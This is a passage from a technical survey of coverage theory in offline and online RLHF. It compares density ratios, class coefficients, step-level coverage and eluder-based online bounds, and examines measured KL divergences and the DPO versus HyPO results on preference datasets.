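Suppose each A in the toy language adds 0.094 to the reward, with η = 0.1 as before. Because the initial model picks its tokens independently and the reward is a sum, the optimal policy adjusts each token's probabilities separately. It picks A 72% of the time, so it is the target policy in the first table. The exponential growth in that table therefore occurs for an optimal policy, but the total reward in this example has a range of 23.6 at 250 tokens, and the range grows in proportion to length.

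Whether rewards behave like this depends on the convention a paper adopts. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) lets each step earn between 0 and 1, so totals range up to H. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) requires every total to lie between 0 and 1. A reward model that gives one score to a finished response may follow either pattern. Its score has a fixed range if it measures whether the answer is correct, but not if it keeps rising with each further relevant point.

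### A restricted reward family can avoid the product

A large density ratio only puts a high upper limit on the class coefficient. For the version that averages a candidate's error e before squaring it, this follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step that first brought √C into the bound:

(E_π*[e])² ≤ E_μ[(π*/μ)²] × E_μ[e²].

The coefficient is therefore at most the average density ratio under the target. If the error is squared before averaging, the coefficient is at most the largest density ratio, because π*(y|x) is never more than that ratio times μ(y|x), and so E_π*[e²] is at most that ratio times E_μ[e²]. Both arguments work for every function e, so restricting the reward family can only lower the coefficient.

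The first bound holds with equality only if the error is proportional to π*/μ. Such an error is enormous on the texts the target favours and tiny on almost everything in the data. A family that contains every function allows such an error, but a linear family may not.

In the toy language, suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the fraction of tokens that are A, so the reward family has a single feature. The behaviour policy picks A half the time, and the target policy writes only A. For a 250-token response, the density ratio is 2^250, or about 2 × 10^75. If we change the behaviour policy so that it never writes the all-A response, the ratio becomes infinite.

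The class coefficient barely notices. Two responses in the data differ in their fraction of A by a random amount whose average square is 1/(2H), or 0.002. The target's fraction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average in the data. As in the linear theorem, with the average features of the data as the reference vector,

C = 0.5²/0.002 = 125.

In general C is H/2, so it grows linearly with length, not exponentially. For the target that picks A 72% of the time, C is 24, while the average density ratio is 2 × 10^19.

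The learner can estimate the value of each A from comparisons between responses with, say, 120 and 130 As, and the linear family applies the same value to responses with 250. If people like some As but dislike a response made up only of As, this extrapolation is wrong, and a coefficient of 125 does not prevent the error.

Uehara and Sun obtain a similar reduction when a state consists of separate factors. Their coefficient is then the worst density ratio for a single factor, which can be far smaller than the ratio for the whole state.

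Zhan and colleagues' lower bound grows with the density ratio of whole responses, but it allows the reward to be any function of the response. The reward models used in practice form a class richer than one with a single feature but smaller than the class of all functions, and neither the upper limit nor this lower bound determines the coefficient for that class.

### Coverage step by step

Reinforcement learning theory can also avoid the product when rewards add up over steps. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to the same state. The data comes from random choices, and the target always takes the first action. The density ratio of the target's trajectory is 2^H, yet a moderate number of samples is enough to evaluate the target, because the data contains the first action many times. Importance sampling treats every sequence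 of actions as a separate case, but a method that uses the fact that the state never changes can pool the samples across steps.

The per-step coefficient C_st, the largest density ratio of any state-action pair at any step, is only 2 here. But the standard results that use C_st assume a recorded reward for each step.

Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that one total per trajectory can be enough. Their method fits a reward function for single steps by least squares, choosing the function whose sums best match the recorded totals. If the totals lie between 0 and 1 and the family G contains the true step rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of any policy π is at most a constant times

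H^(3/2) × √(C_st log(|G|/δ)/n).

The proof depends on a lemma that carries the error in a total from the data to another policy. Ren and Xie use a sharper version, which they credit to Yurun Yuan and colleagues. For any function g of a state and action,

(E_π[sum of g])² / E_μ[(sum of g)²] ≤ H × C_st,

where the sums run over the steps of a trajectory. With g as the error in the reward for one step, the left side is the averaged class coefficient for errors that add up over steps. Additive rewards are thus one more restricted family. In the toy language, let the state record only the position in the text. For the target that picks A 72% of the time, C_st is 1.44, so the class coefficient is at most 360 at 250 tokens.

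Ren and Xie add pessimism, so their guarantee requires coverage of only the target. For total rewards between 0 and H, they bound the loss at order H²√(C_st/n), ignoring logarithms and assuming exact function families and enough training iterations. They also prove that no method can improve on H²/√n in the worst case, even when C_st is at most 2. At H = 250, keeping the loss to a tenth of the reward range would take about 6 million trajectories if the constants were 1, but this number grows only polynomially with length.

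The result extends to preferences between trajectories when the step rewards are fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. The loss depends on H and C_st in the same way, except for factors that come from applying the comparison model to total rewards between 0 and H. The stated rate holds that model fixed, so it doesn't show how these factors change with length. Under the sigmoid, the corresponding constants in the 2023 theorems, 1/γ and κ, grow exponentially with the reward range.

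This doesn't contradict the earlier example with plain sentences and jokes, where C_st was 2 but no number of comparisons between ab and ba could reveal the better kind of sentence. Both newer papers assume that one policy produced the data by choosing each action from the current state alone. If the state is just the position, such a policy can't produce only ab and ba, because its second sentence would have to depend on its first. A policy that picks each kind half the time at each position would also write aa and bb, and comparing those two would reveal the better kind. If the state includes the first sentence, a policy can produce only ab and ba, but then the data never contain the action a in the state "a first", so C_st is infinite.

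Additivity is also essential. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the total reward is a product of zeros and ones. They construct problems with C_st of at most 2 in which any learner, given n labelled trajectories, has an expected loss of at least ¼(1 − n × 2^(1−H)) on some problem. The learner's task is like finding the combination of a lock when the only feedback is whether it opened. With H = 30 steps, this lower bound falls below 1/8 only when n exceeds about 268 million. A proof or program that is worthless after a single mistake has a reward of this form if the labels cover only the final result.

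### For text, the last step is the whole response

The papers on step-level coverage are aimed at language models. Jia and colleagues discuss the steps of a model's reasoning and claim in their introduction a potentially exponential improvement for DPO, because its bound would contain C_st instead of the trajectory coefficient C_tr. How much of this improvement applies to text depends on how a state is defined.

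Jia and colleagues show that C_st never exceeds C_tr. The frequency of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of sums can't exceed the largest ratio of corresponding terms. The gap between the two coefficients therefore comes from trajectories that share a state, as all of them do in Jiang and Xie's one-state problem.

A language model picks its next token from the prompt and everything written so far, so the usual choice of state is the whole prefix. Two different prefixes never lead to the same state, since later tokens don't erase earlier ones. At the last step, the state is the response without its final token and the action is that token. Only one trajectory passes through this pair, namely the response itself, so the ratio at the last step is

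π*(y|x)/μ(y|x).

(For responses of different lengths, the last action is the marker that ends the text.) C_st is at least the largest of these ratios, which is C_tr, and at most C_tr by Jia and colleagues' inequality. The two coefficients are therefore equal when the state is the prefix, so replacing one with the other gives no improvement.

C_st depends on how often each policy reaches a prefix, as well as on the ratio of next-token probabilities, π*(token | prefix)/μ(token | prefix). It can therefore be very large even when that ratio stays close to 1. In the toy language, the largest next-token ratio is 1.44. C_st is also 1.44 if the state is only the position, but 4 × 10^39 at 250 tokens if the state is the prefix.

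A coarser state would restore the saving where it is justified. In a long calculation, many differently worded prefixes may reach the same intermediate result, and perhaps only that result matters for the rest of the solution. But the theorems would then apply only if the model that wrote the data chose each step from the intermediate result alone, and real models also respond to the wording. The reward for each step would also have to depend only on the intermediate result and the step taken.

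Requiring rewards to be additive over tokens gives no advantage if the reward for a token may depend on the entire prefix. Any reward function on whole responses can then be written as a sum over tokens, with the full score assigned to the last token and zero to the others. The requirement therefore excludes no reward functions, and the class coefficient can be as large as it is for an unrestricted family.

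## What has been measured on real models and preference data

Ye and colleagues base their doubts about fixed datasets mainly on two numbers. They took the first, an average density ratio above exp(25), from an earlier paper on training an assistant. They measured the second, a KL divergence of 456.4 nats, between two of Google's Gemma models. Both numbers compare the probabilities that two language models give to whole responses, but neither is the comparison required for their theorem.

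### The training curves behind exp(25)

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai et al. (2022) trained seven policies ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Ye et al. and Dong et al. cite a figure in that paper for the density ratio, and Xiong et al. cite it for a KL divergence from the initial model that can exceed 25.

The figure's horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence, not a density ratio, and its vertical axis is the reward model's score. Each curve follows one policy through PPO training. Bai and colleagues estimated the divergence on the policy's own samples, so it is KL(π ‖ π0), and they report that it typically stays below 100 nats.

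A divergence of 25 nats appears at 5 on the horizontal axis. By Jensen's inequality, the average of π/π0 under the trained policy is at least exp(25), or about 7 × 10^10. Under the initial model, the ratio averages 1 however far training has gone, because π0 cancels and the probabilities of π sum to one.

In these curves, the score rose roughly linearly with √KL. Bai and colleagues inferred that the policy changes little enough during most of the training for a small-change approximation to hold. If a policy changes by a small amount δ, its expected reward should change in proportion to δ and its KL divergence in proportion to δ², so reward should be linear in √KL. This is compatible with a huge density ratio over a whole response, because 25 nats spread over 250 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token.

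They also suggest that training may act much like best-of-N sampling from the initial model. Best-of-N sampling diverges from that model by at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, so reaching 25 nats this way would take about 2 × 10^11 samples per prompt.

For the 52-billion-parameter policy, divergence from the initial model is close to divergence from the data, though the two can differ in general. The initial model generated the responses in more than half of the comparisons used to train these reward models. Most of the other comparisons came from best-of-N sampling from the same model, usually with N = 16. Best-of-16 sampling can make a response at most 16 times as likely, so including these samples lowers the divergence by at most ln 16, or 2.8 nats. A policy 25 nats from its initial model is therefore at least 22 nats from this data, and the average density ratio is at least 4.5 × 10^9. This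 argument does not apply to the smaller policies, which learned from data generated by a much larger model.

However, the curves show snapshots of policies in training against an imperfect reward model, whereas the theorem's target is the optimal policy. The KL weight was 0.001, so the penalty at 100 nats is only 0.1, and Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left it out. With that weight and rewards in a range of 1, the cap exp(R/η) is exp(1000), so the optimal policy could be much further away than any snapshot. The optimal policy for a larger KL weight could be much closer.

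### The divergence between two Gemma models

Ye and colleagues took 15,000 prompts, but no responses, from UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset. They used Gemma-7B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, as the behaviour policy for aligning the smaller Gemma-2B-it. The average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4 nats, and exp(456.4) is about 10^198.

Ye and colleagues report this average but not the length of the responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) lists a length of 275 tokens for UltraFeedback's preferred responses. If the Gemma responses were about as long, the divergence is 1.7 nats per token, which means one model typically makes a token about five times as likely as the other does. That is a large difference for two models of the same family, and a minority of prompts with extreme values may account for much of it.

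The theorem depends on KL(π* ‖ μ), an average over responses from the target policy π*. In this test, μ is the 7B model, π0 is the 2B model, and neither is π*. Ye and colleagues do not state the direction of the KL divergence they report, but it is probably KL(μ ‖ π0), because they name the 7B model first and it generated the responses.

A large KL(μ ‖ π0) is compatible with good coverage. Suppose the 7B model writes half of its responses in one style and half in another, while the 2B model almost always uses the first style and gives the second a total probability of e^−914. Within each style, the two models are identical. KL(μ ‖ π0) is then 456 nats, yet half of the data is in the 2B model's usual style, and π0/μ never exceeds 2. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and KL(π0 ‖ μ) is probably large too, but the 456.4 figure does not determine its size.

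If the figure is KL(π0 ‖ μ) instead, it is strong evidence of a large density ratio for the target as well. With preferences between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every response at least e^(−1/η) times its probability under π0. For each prompt, summing over responses,

E_π*[π*/μ] = Σ π*²/μ ≥ e^(−2/η) × Σ π0²/μ = e^(−2/η) × E_π0[π0/μ].

With η = 0.1, the exponent falls by 20 to 436.4, but the average ratio is still above 10^189 because the KL penalty keeps the target near a model that the data covers poorly.

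Even then, the class coefficient could be moderate, because the density ratio is only an upper limit on it.

### Who wrote the open preference datasets

Bai and colleagues' own comparisons became the open dataset HH-RLHF, and nearly all of its responses come from 52-billion-parameter models in one family.

| Part | Writer | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
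| Rejection sampling | Best of usually 16 samples from the initial model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The base part is data from π0 for Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter model, but for an outside developer it comes from another company's model, whose probabilities are not public.

Xiong and colleagues reduced this mismatch in their experiments by keeping the helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF but replacing the responses. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the dataset's preferred responses, used it to generate two new responses to each prompt, and labelled these with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. After filtering, 77,000 training pairs remained.

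Ye and colleagues also generated new pairs for their offline experiments, using 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with IPO, a relative of DPO. The trained model beat its initial version in 88% of comparisons with a KL weight of 0.1, and in 71% with a weight of 1. The same preference model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so these win rates measure success only by that model's standard. With 60,000 pairs and the constants from the earlier example, their theorem is informative only if C is below 47. Offline training can thus improve a policy even when the theorem may guarantee nothing useful, though beating the initial model is a much weaker result than matching the optimal policy.

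*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's creators collected four responses to each prompt from several language models. GPT-4 then scored them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three. This selection changes the relative frequency of responses by at most a factor of three, or 1.1 nats. A distance of tens or hundreds of nats from a trained model must therefore come from which language models generated the responses.

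Mixing writers limits π0/μ only if the initial model is one of them. If the pool contains only other models, they may all assign tiny probabilities to the initial model's typical wording, even if there are many of them.

Preference datasets that combine responses from several models are still in use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) builds one this way, using active learning to choose which pairs to label. It also tests how the size and diversity of the model pool affect benchmark scores after DPO training, but these scores do not measure how far the trained model's response distribution is from the pool's.

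*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the shift as a setting to tune. Its experiments offer three sources of pairs:

- the dataset's own responses;
- the best and worst of six responses from the initial model, as scored by a reward model;
- a random two of those six.

Each source is used with and without prior fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses, which makes six settings. The fine-tuning moves π0 towards μ, and the new responses move μ towards π0, so both should reduce the π0/μ part of the density ratio. Trying all six settings lets each training method run under favourable conditions without the need to measure the shift between π0 and μ.

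*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares datasets directly, using simple statistics such as length. In UltraFeedback, for instance, the preferred response is longer in 56% of pairs. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, response sources and labelling rules. According to the paper, the drop in reward-model performance from one dataset to another therefore has no single identifiable cause, and a shift in responses is only one possibility.

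### Why the density ratio is hard to measure

Anyone with access to a trained model can compute the probability it gives to a response in a dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) plots the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses for versions of Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B trained on the UltraFeedback or Capybara dataset.

These plots give log π(y|x) for responses from μ. A KL divergence also requires log μ(y|x), which outsiders cannot compute when a proprietary model wrote the responses. Even with both, averaging over the dataset would give KL(μ ‖ π), the wrong direction for the theorem. Coverage is poor when the policy writes text that the data does not contain. A very low policy probability for a dataset response shows only that the data contains text the policy would not write, which is harmless in itself.

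The average density ratio would be hard to estimate even with access to both models. In the toy language, with 250 tokens and a target that picks A 72% of the time, the KL divergence is 25 nats and can be estimated to within about 0.4 from a thousand target samples. The average density ratio is 2 × 10^19, but most of it comes from responses with around 217 As. Responses from the target contain 180 As on average, and the highest count in a thousand samples is usually about 202, so the sample average would typically be more than a hundred times too low.

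Statisticians often summarise density ratios by the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average density ratio under the target. It is roughly the number of responses from the target that would be as useful as n reweighted responses from μ. With 100,000 responses and an average ratio of exp(25), it is about one millionth of a response. But the usual estimate, the squared sum of the observed weights divided by the sum of their squares, can never fall below 1, so it cannot measure how far below 1 the true value is.

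Xiong and colleagues give a related calculation for rejection sampling, which draws responses from π0 and accepts each with a probability chosen so that accepted responses follow the optimal policy. The acceptance rate is one divided by the largest density ratio. In their example, the best response has a reward 1 higher than a typical one and η is 0.1, so the method accepts about one response in 22,000. They propose approaching the optimal policy through a sequence of policies with gradually smaller KL weights. With 11 steps, each step accepts about 40% of responses.

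### What the errors of reward models show

The class coefficient depends on reward errors, so tests of reward models bear on it more directly than response probabilities do. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The gap is an estimate of how much the first model overvalues the learned policy's responses, though it misses mistakes that both models share. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

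A second test compared the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy with the scores of responses in the data. The policy's scores stayed within the usual range of the data on helpfulness prompts but reached the upper tail on red-teaming prompts, where users try to provoke harmful answers. At least along this single dimension, the dataset therefore covered the policy adequately on helpfulness prompts but thinly on red-teaming prompts.

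Part of the cause was that Bai and colleagues, when collecting the red-teaming data, asked labellers to choose the more harmful response and continued the conversation from there. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but after the first turn there were few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More comparisons collected the same way would not have supplied them. Some earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any distress, which Bai and colleagues attribute to training too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

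Other results suggest that reward models can remain useful outside their training data. Bai and colleagues collected almost all of their comparisons from 52-billion-parameter models, and they considered responses from much smaller models out of distribution for the reward models. Training was less stable when these smaller models were the policies, but policies more than fifty times smaller still improved.

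Ye and colleagues tested two models based on Llama 3-8B on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons between responses. The models' training data contained little mathematics or code, so the researchers regard the benchmark's reasoning questions as out of distribution. A Bradley–Terry reward model chose the better answer on 88% of these questions, and a model that reads both responses together did so on 95%. On difficult chat comparisons, both were right only about 65% of the time. Scarcity in the training data evidently does not determine the error by itself. The class coefficient cannot be calculated from these accuracies, because the test responses do not come from a target policy and the coefficient depends on the worst candidate in the family.

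A developer can estimate a class coefficient if the features are fixed, as the linear theorem assumes. To estimate the coefficient in the January 2023 theorem, the developer could use the inputs to a reward model's last layer as the features φ, compute the covariance matrix Σ from the dataset's pairs, and generate responses with a candidate target policy. The calculation doesn't use response probabilities, so it also works when proprietary models generated the dataset's responses.

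This number is on a very different scale from a density ratio. Suppose there is one prompt, both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, v is the average feature vector of the data, and λ is negligible. Then C = s²/2, where s is the distance between v and the target's average features, measured in standard deviations of the data along the direction that makes s largest. If s is 5, C is 12.5. For C to reach exp(25), s would have to be about 380,000, which requires a direction in which the dataset hardly varies. Real datasets may have such directions, but none of the works discussed here reports the calculation.

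For a reward network whose features can change, a developer can at least find a lower limit on the class coefficient, because the coefficient is a maximum over candidate rewards and no single candidate's error ratio can exceed it. In an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, where a gold model supplies the true rewards, one could measure a proxy's squared error in the target policy's advantage over a reference policy and divide it by the proxy's average squared error on the recorded pairs. A large ratio would be direct evidence of poor coverage, but a small ratio would be less conclusive, because another network might fit the same comparisons equally well and be far more wrong about the target policy's responses.

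## Coverage as an explanation of why fresh data helps, 2024 to 2026

If no fixed dataset covers the policies worth reaching, a developer can keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains. Xiong et al. and Ye et al. both recommend this and prove guarantees for online learning that assume nothing about coverage. Fresh data helps in most experiments, but they tend to change several things at once, so it is less clear that better coverage is the reason.

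### What replaces coverage in the online theorems

In an offline bound, the shift coefficient converts an error on the data into an error under another policy. An online learner chooses which policies generate the data, so it can test its own policy directly. In each round, it compares responses from its current best policy with responses from a second policy, which both papers call the enhancer. If the earlier data already determine the outcomes of these comparisons, the estimate is accurate for them. Otherwise, the new labels add information. A guarantee follows if the labels can add information in only a limited number of rounds.

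For linear rewards, the limit comes from the number of features. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and let M be λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over all earlier pairs. The uncertainty about a new pair is √(zᵀM⁻¹z). Each comparison enlarges M in the direction of z and so lowers the uncertainty about later pairs that differ in the same way. With d features there are only d independent directions. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma which states that, for vectors of length at most 1, the uncertainty can exceed a level c at most

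3d/log(1 + c²) × log(1 + 1/(λ log(1 + c²)))

times. With ten features, λ = 0.01 and c = 1, the limit is 215, however many comparisons follow.

Ye and colleagues extend the idea to any family 𝒫 of preference functions. Let P̂ be the estimate at round t. The information ratio Γ of a new pair of policies is defined by

Γ² = max over P in 𝒫 of (average of P − P̂ on the new pair)² / (λ + sum over earlier rounds of the average of (P − P̂)²).

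Γ² is large when some candidate P agrees with P̂ on all the earlier comparisons but disagrees with it on the new ones. The eluder coefficient is the largest total of min(1, Γ²) that any sequence of policies can produce in T rounds. It therefore measures how often candidates that agree on the earlier data can still disagree on new data. Like the class coefficient, Γ² divides a squared error on new responses by a squared error on the data, but here the denominator grows each round as the learner adds data it chose.

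Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit P̂ to all the comparisons so far, and compute the equilibrium policy for it.
2. Choose as the enhancer the policy with the largest Γ against this equilibrium policy.
3. Sample m prompts, draw one response from each of the two policies, and collect the labels.

If T is at least twice the eluder coefficient, the average of min(1, Γ²) is at most 1/2, so at least one round has Γ² ≤ 1/2. The information ratio in that round is small even for the most uncertain opponent, so the estimate is accurate for the equilibrium policy against every opponent. The offline theorem requires coverage of the target paired with every opponent for the same conclusion. The online theorem guarantees only that one of the T policies is good, and a validation set is needed to identify it.

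A loss of at most ε requires 18T² log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε² comparisons. Suppose the eluder coefficient stays at 10, so that T is 20, and log(|𝒫|/δ) is 10 as in the earlier example. A loss of 0.1 then requires about 10 million comparisons. The offline theorem requires 32,000 × C for the same loss, so the online guarantee requires fewer comparisons once C exceeds about 300. For C = e^25, it requires fewer by a factor of 200 million.

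This saving depends on the family. If 𝒫 contains every possible preference function, a comparison gives no information about any other pair, and the theorem needs at least as many rounds as there are pairs of responses. The online theorems thus replace an assumption about the data with one about the reward or preference family. Neither paper computes the eluder coefficient for a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues describe even estimating a network's uncertainty as an open problem.

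For linear rewards, the theorem of Xiong and colleagues requires about d log d rounds and, ignoring logarithms, d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. The constant γ is the same as in the January 2023 theorem, so the exponential dependence on the reward range remains. For a reward model whose last layer has 4,096 inputs, the theorem requires about 44,000 rounds, whereas the experiments in both papers used three.

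Xiong and colleagues also prove a hybrid guarantee for a learner that starts with an offline dataset. The second response then comes from a fixed reference policy, which removes the search for an uncertain enhancer, but the offline data must cover the target relative to that reference. When the offline and online parts are about equally large, the number of comparisons is of order (d² + dC)/(γ²ε²), where C is the coefficient of the offline data. Meta's Llama 2 project had roughly this balance, with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The bound does not count the coverage that the new comparisons add, so Xiong and colleagues regard it as conservative.

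In practice, developers replace the enhancer with heuristics. Anthropic compared models from different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature. Both papers mainly use best-of-n sampling from the current policy. This method keeps the enhancer close to the main policy and makes the two responses differ in quality, but it does not select pairs on which the candidate functions disagree. The papers' experiments therefore test the use of fresh data, but only loosely test the exploration in the theorems.

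### Why DPO needs more coverage

DPO relies on a rearrangement of the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective:

r(x, y) = η log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + η log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO then chooses the policy that minimises the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(η log(π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)) − η log(π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x))),

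where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The quantity η log(π/π0) acts as an implicit reward.

Xiong and colleagues (Appendix E) consider what the DPO loss determines when the number of comparisons is infinite. At the minimum, π(y1|x)/π(y2|x) equals π*(y1|x)/π*(y2|x) for every two responses that the behaviour policy μ can generate. The loss fixes only these ratios, so it leaves open the total probability of the covered responses and how the policy divides the rest among responses that μ never generates. DPO is therefore guaranteed to reach π* only if μ gives positive probability to every response that π* can generate. Since π* is π0 multiplied by a positive factor, it can generate whatever π0 can. A language model like π0 gives some probability to every text, so μ must do so too.

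Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this observation into a formal separation between DPO and PPO-style RLHF. They call the second method online because the policy samples its own responses during training. Its reward model still learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so in the terms used here both methods are offline RLHF. Their theorems take π0 as the behaviour policy and use two coverage conditions:

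- Global coverage requires π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt and response.
- Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_ε, only for policies whose KL divergence from π0 is at most ε.

Proposition 4.1 shows how DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose one prompt has three responses, and π0 gives y1 and y2 probability 1/2 each and y3 probability 0. If y1 and y2 have equal rewards, the optimal policy is π0 itself. With η = 0.1, suppose another policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both y1 and y2. Each probability then falls by a factor of e^(−0.1), to 45.2%, and the missing 9.5% goes to y3. The implicit reward is almost exact on everything in the data, but the policy's KL divergence from π0 is infinite, and so is the penalty.

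The proposition assumes, in DPO's favor, that training determines the level of the implicit reward on y1 and y2 to within 0.01. The actual loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for y1 and y2, so a policy that writes y3 99% of the time and divides the rest equally between y1 and y2 has the same loss as the optimal policy. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. Both results show that a bad policy can do well on the loss, but not that gradient descent from π0 would find it.

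For a real language model the penalty is finite, because no text has probability zero. If π0 gives y3 probability e^(−50), the policy with 9.5% on y3 has a KL divergence of 4.4 nats, so the penalty is 0.44 with η = 0.1. The policy's implicit reward is 4.8 higher for y3 than for y1, although no comparison involved y3.

A separate reward model can prevent this jump if its outputs have a limited range. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO-style RLHF could fail in the same way if the learned reward for y3 were unbounded, so they assume that all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. They argue that this is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. Under this assumption, the KL divergence of the trained policy from π0 is at most 2R′/η. With R′ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the probability of y3 can rise by a factor of at most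 e^10, from e^(−50) to e^(−40).

In both guarantees, the loss is at most a constant times the coverage coefficient times e, where e² is the mean squared error of the reward under π0. The coefficient is C_glo for DPO and C_ε for RLHF, with ε = 2R′/η. It appears without a square root because the proof changes the distribution of both responses in a pair, and each change contributes one factor of C to the squared error. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows with C².

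Both coefficients are large for long responses. C_glo is at least the number of possible responses, because some response must have a probability no higher than one over that number. In the toy language with 250 tokens and an even split, C_glo is 2^250, or about 2 × 10^75. Local coverage is hardly better. Even with ε of only 1 nat, a policy can write one particular response 0.6% of the time, which gives a density ratio of about 10^73. Song and colleagues note that C_ε can be exponentially large and assume that it is reasonable.

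The proof can do without this assumption, however, because it uses the density ratios of only two policies, the optimal one and the learned one. Both are exact solutions for bounded rewards, so the cap from the earlier discussion of response length applies to each. With rewards in a range of 1 and η = 0.1, the cap is 22,000 at any length. The cap is still large, and its square is 5 × 10^8, but both are far smaller than 2 × 10^75, and this difference supports the separation in the worst case.

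Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the target alone is not enough for RLHF without explicit pessimism. A 2025 theorem by Wu, Yang and colleagues shows that it can be enough under a KL penalty, though with a factor that grows exponentially in 1/η.

### HyPO: the same comparisons with a KL penalty on new samples

The separation suggests a remedy that needs no new labels. DPO controls the policy only on responses in the dataset, so Song and colleagues add a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses. Each step of their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded comparisons, samples two new responses per prompt from the current policy, and uses them to reduce the policy's divergence from π0. A policy that had moved 9.5% of its probability to y3 would soon sample y3 and incur the penalty.

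They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries.

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO moved the smaller model by at least 0.8 nats per token even though its loss comes from a KL-regularised objective. In a longer run of five passes through the data, HyPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO.

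This is a fairly clean test because both methods use the same labels and compared responses, so the improvement must come from the penalty on new samples, as the theory predicts. But PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO in earlier work with the same setup, and Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain every advantage of online RLHF. For example, a learned reward model might generalise better.

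The evidence from a second experiment is weaker. The last four layers of Llama 3-8B-Instruct were trained on UltraFeedback, and the resulting models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a penalty on length, so the KL penalty may not account for the whole difference. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO.

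### When missing responses do no harm

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The lost probability must go to texts outside the dataset, which may be better or worse. Song and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether the model can generalise from the responses it has seen.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contains only the first two. Let the true weights be 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons between the first two responses show a reward difference of 4.5, and because rewards are linear in the features, the third response must be better than the second by another 4.5. Both DPO and RLHF then correctly move probability to the third response, even though it isn't in the data. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the first response the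 best and reverse the conclusion.) The class coefficient is finite here even though the density ratio is infinite.

A simulation gave the same result with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Song and colleagues then removed the features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, with comparisons among only half of them. DPO again moved probability to the unseen half, but now it had no information about which of those responses were good.

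The counterexample with y3 is therefore a worst case for a policy family that can assign any probability to any response. Language models lie somewhere between the two simulations, and if they extrapolate well, they need less than global coverage as defined by density ratios.

### New labels or new responses

Xiong and colleagues compared offline and hybrid training with the same number of labels. Offline DPO trained on their 77,000 regenerated HH-RLHF pairs described earlier. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected 52,000 new ones in later rounds, each comparing a response from the current policy with one from the initial model. The reward model that labelled the original pairs also served as the "gold" model for labelling the new pairs and for evaluation.

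Two other methods, RSO and multi-step RSO, generated new responses but used no new gold labels. Both trained a reward model on the offline comparisons, used it to select and label the responses, and ran DPO on the result. RSO applied the rejection sampling described earlier in a single step, while multi-step RSO applied it in three steps with decreasing KL weights.

| Method | New responses | New gold labels | Gold reward, HH-RLHF prompts | Gold reward, UltraFeedback prompts | Average length |
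|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | yes | no | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | yes | no | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
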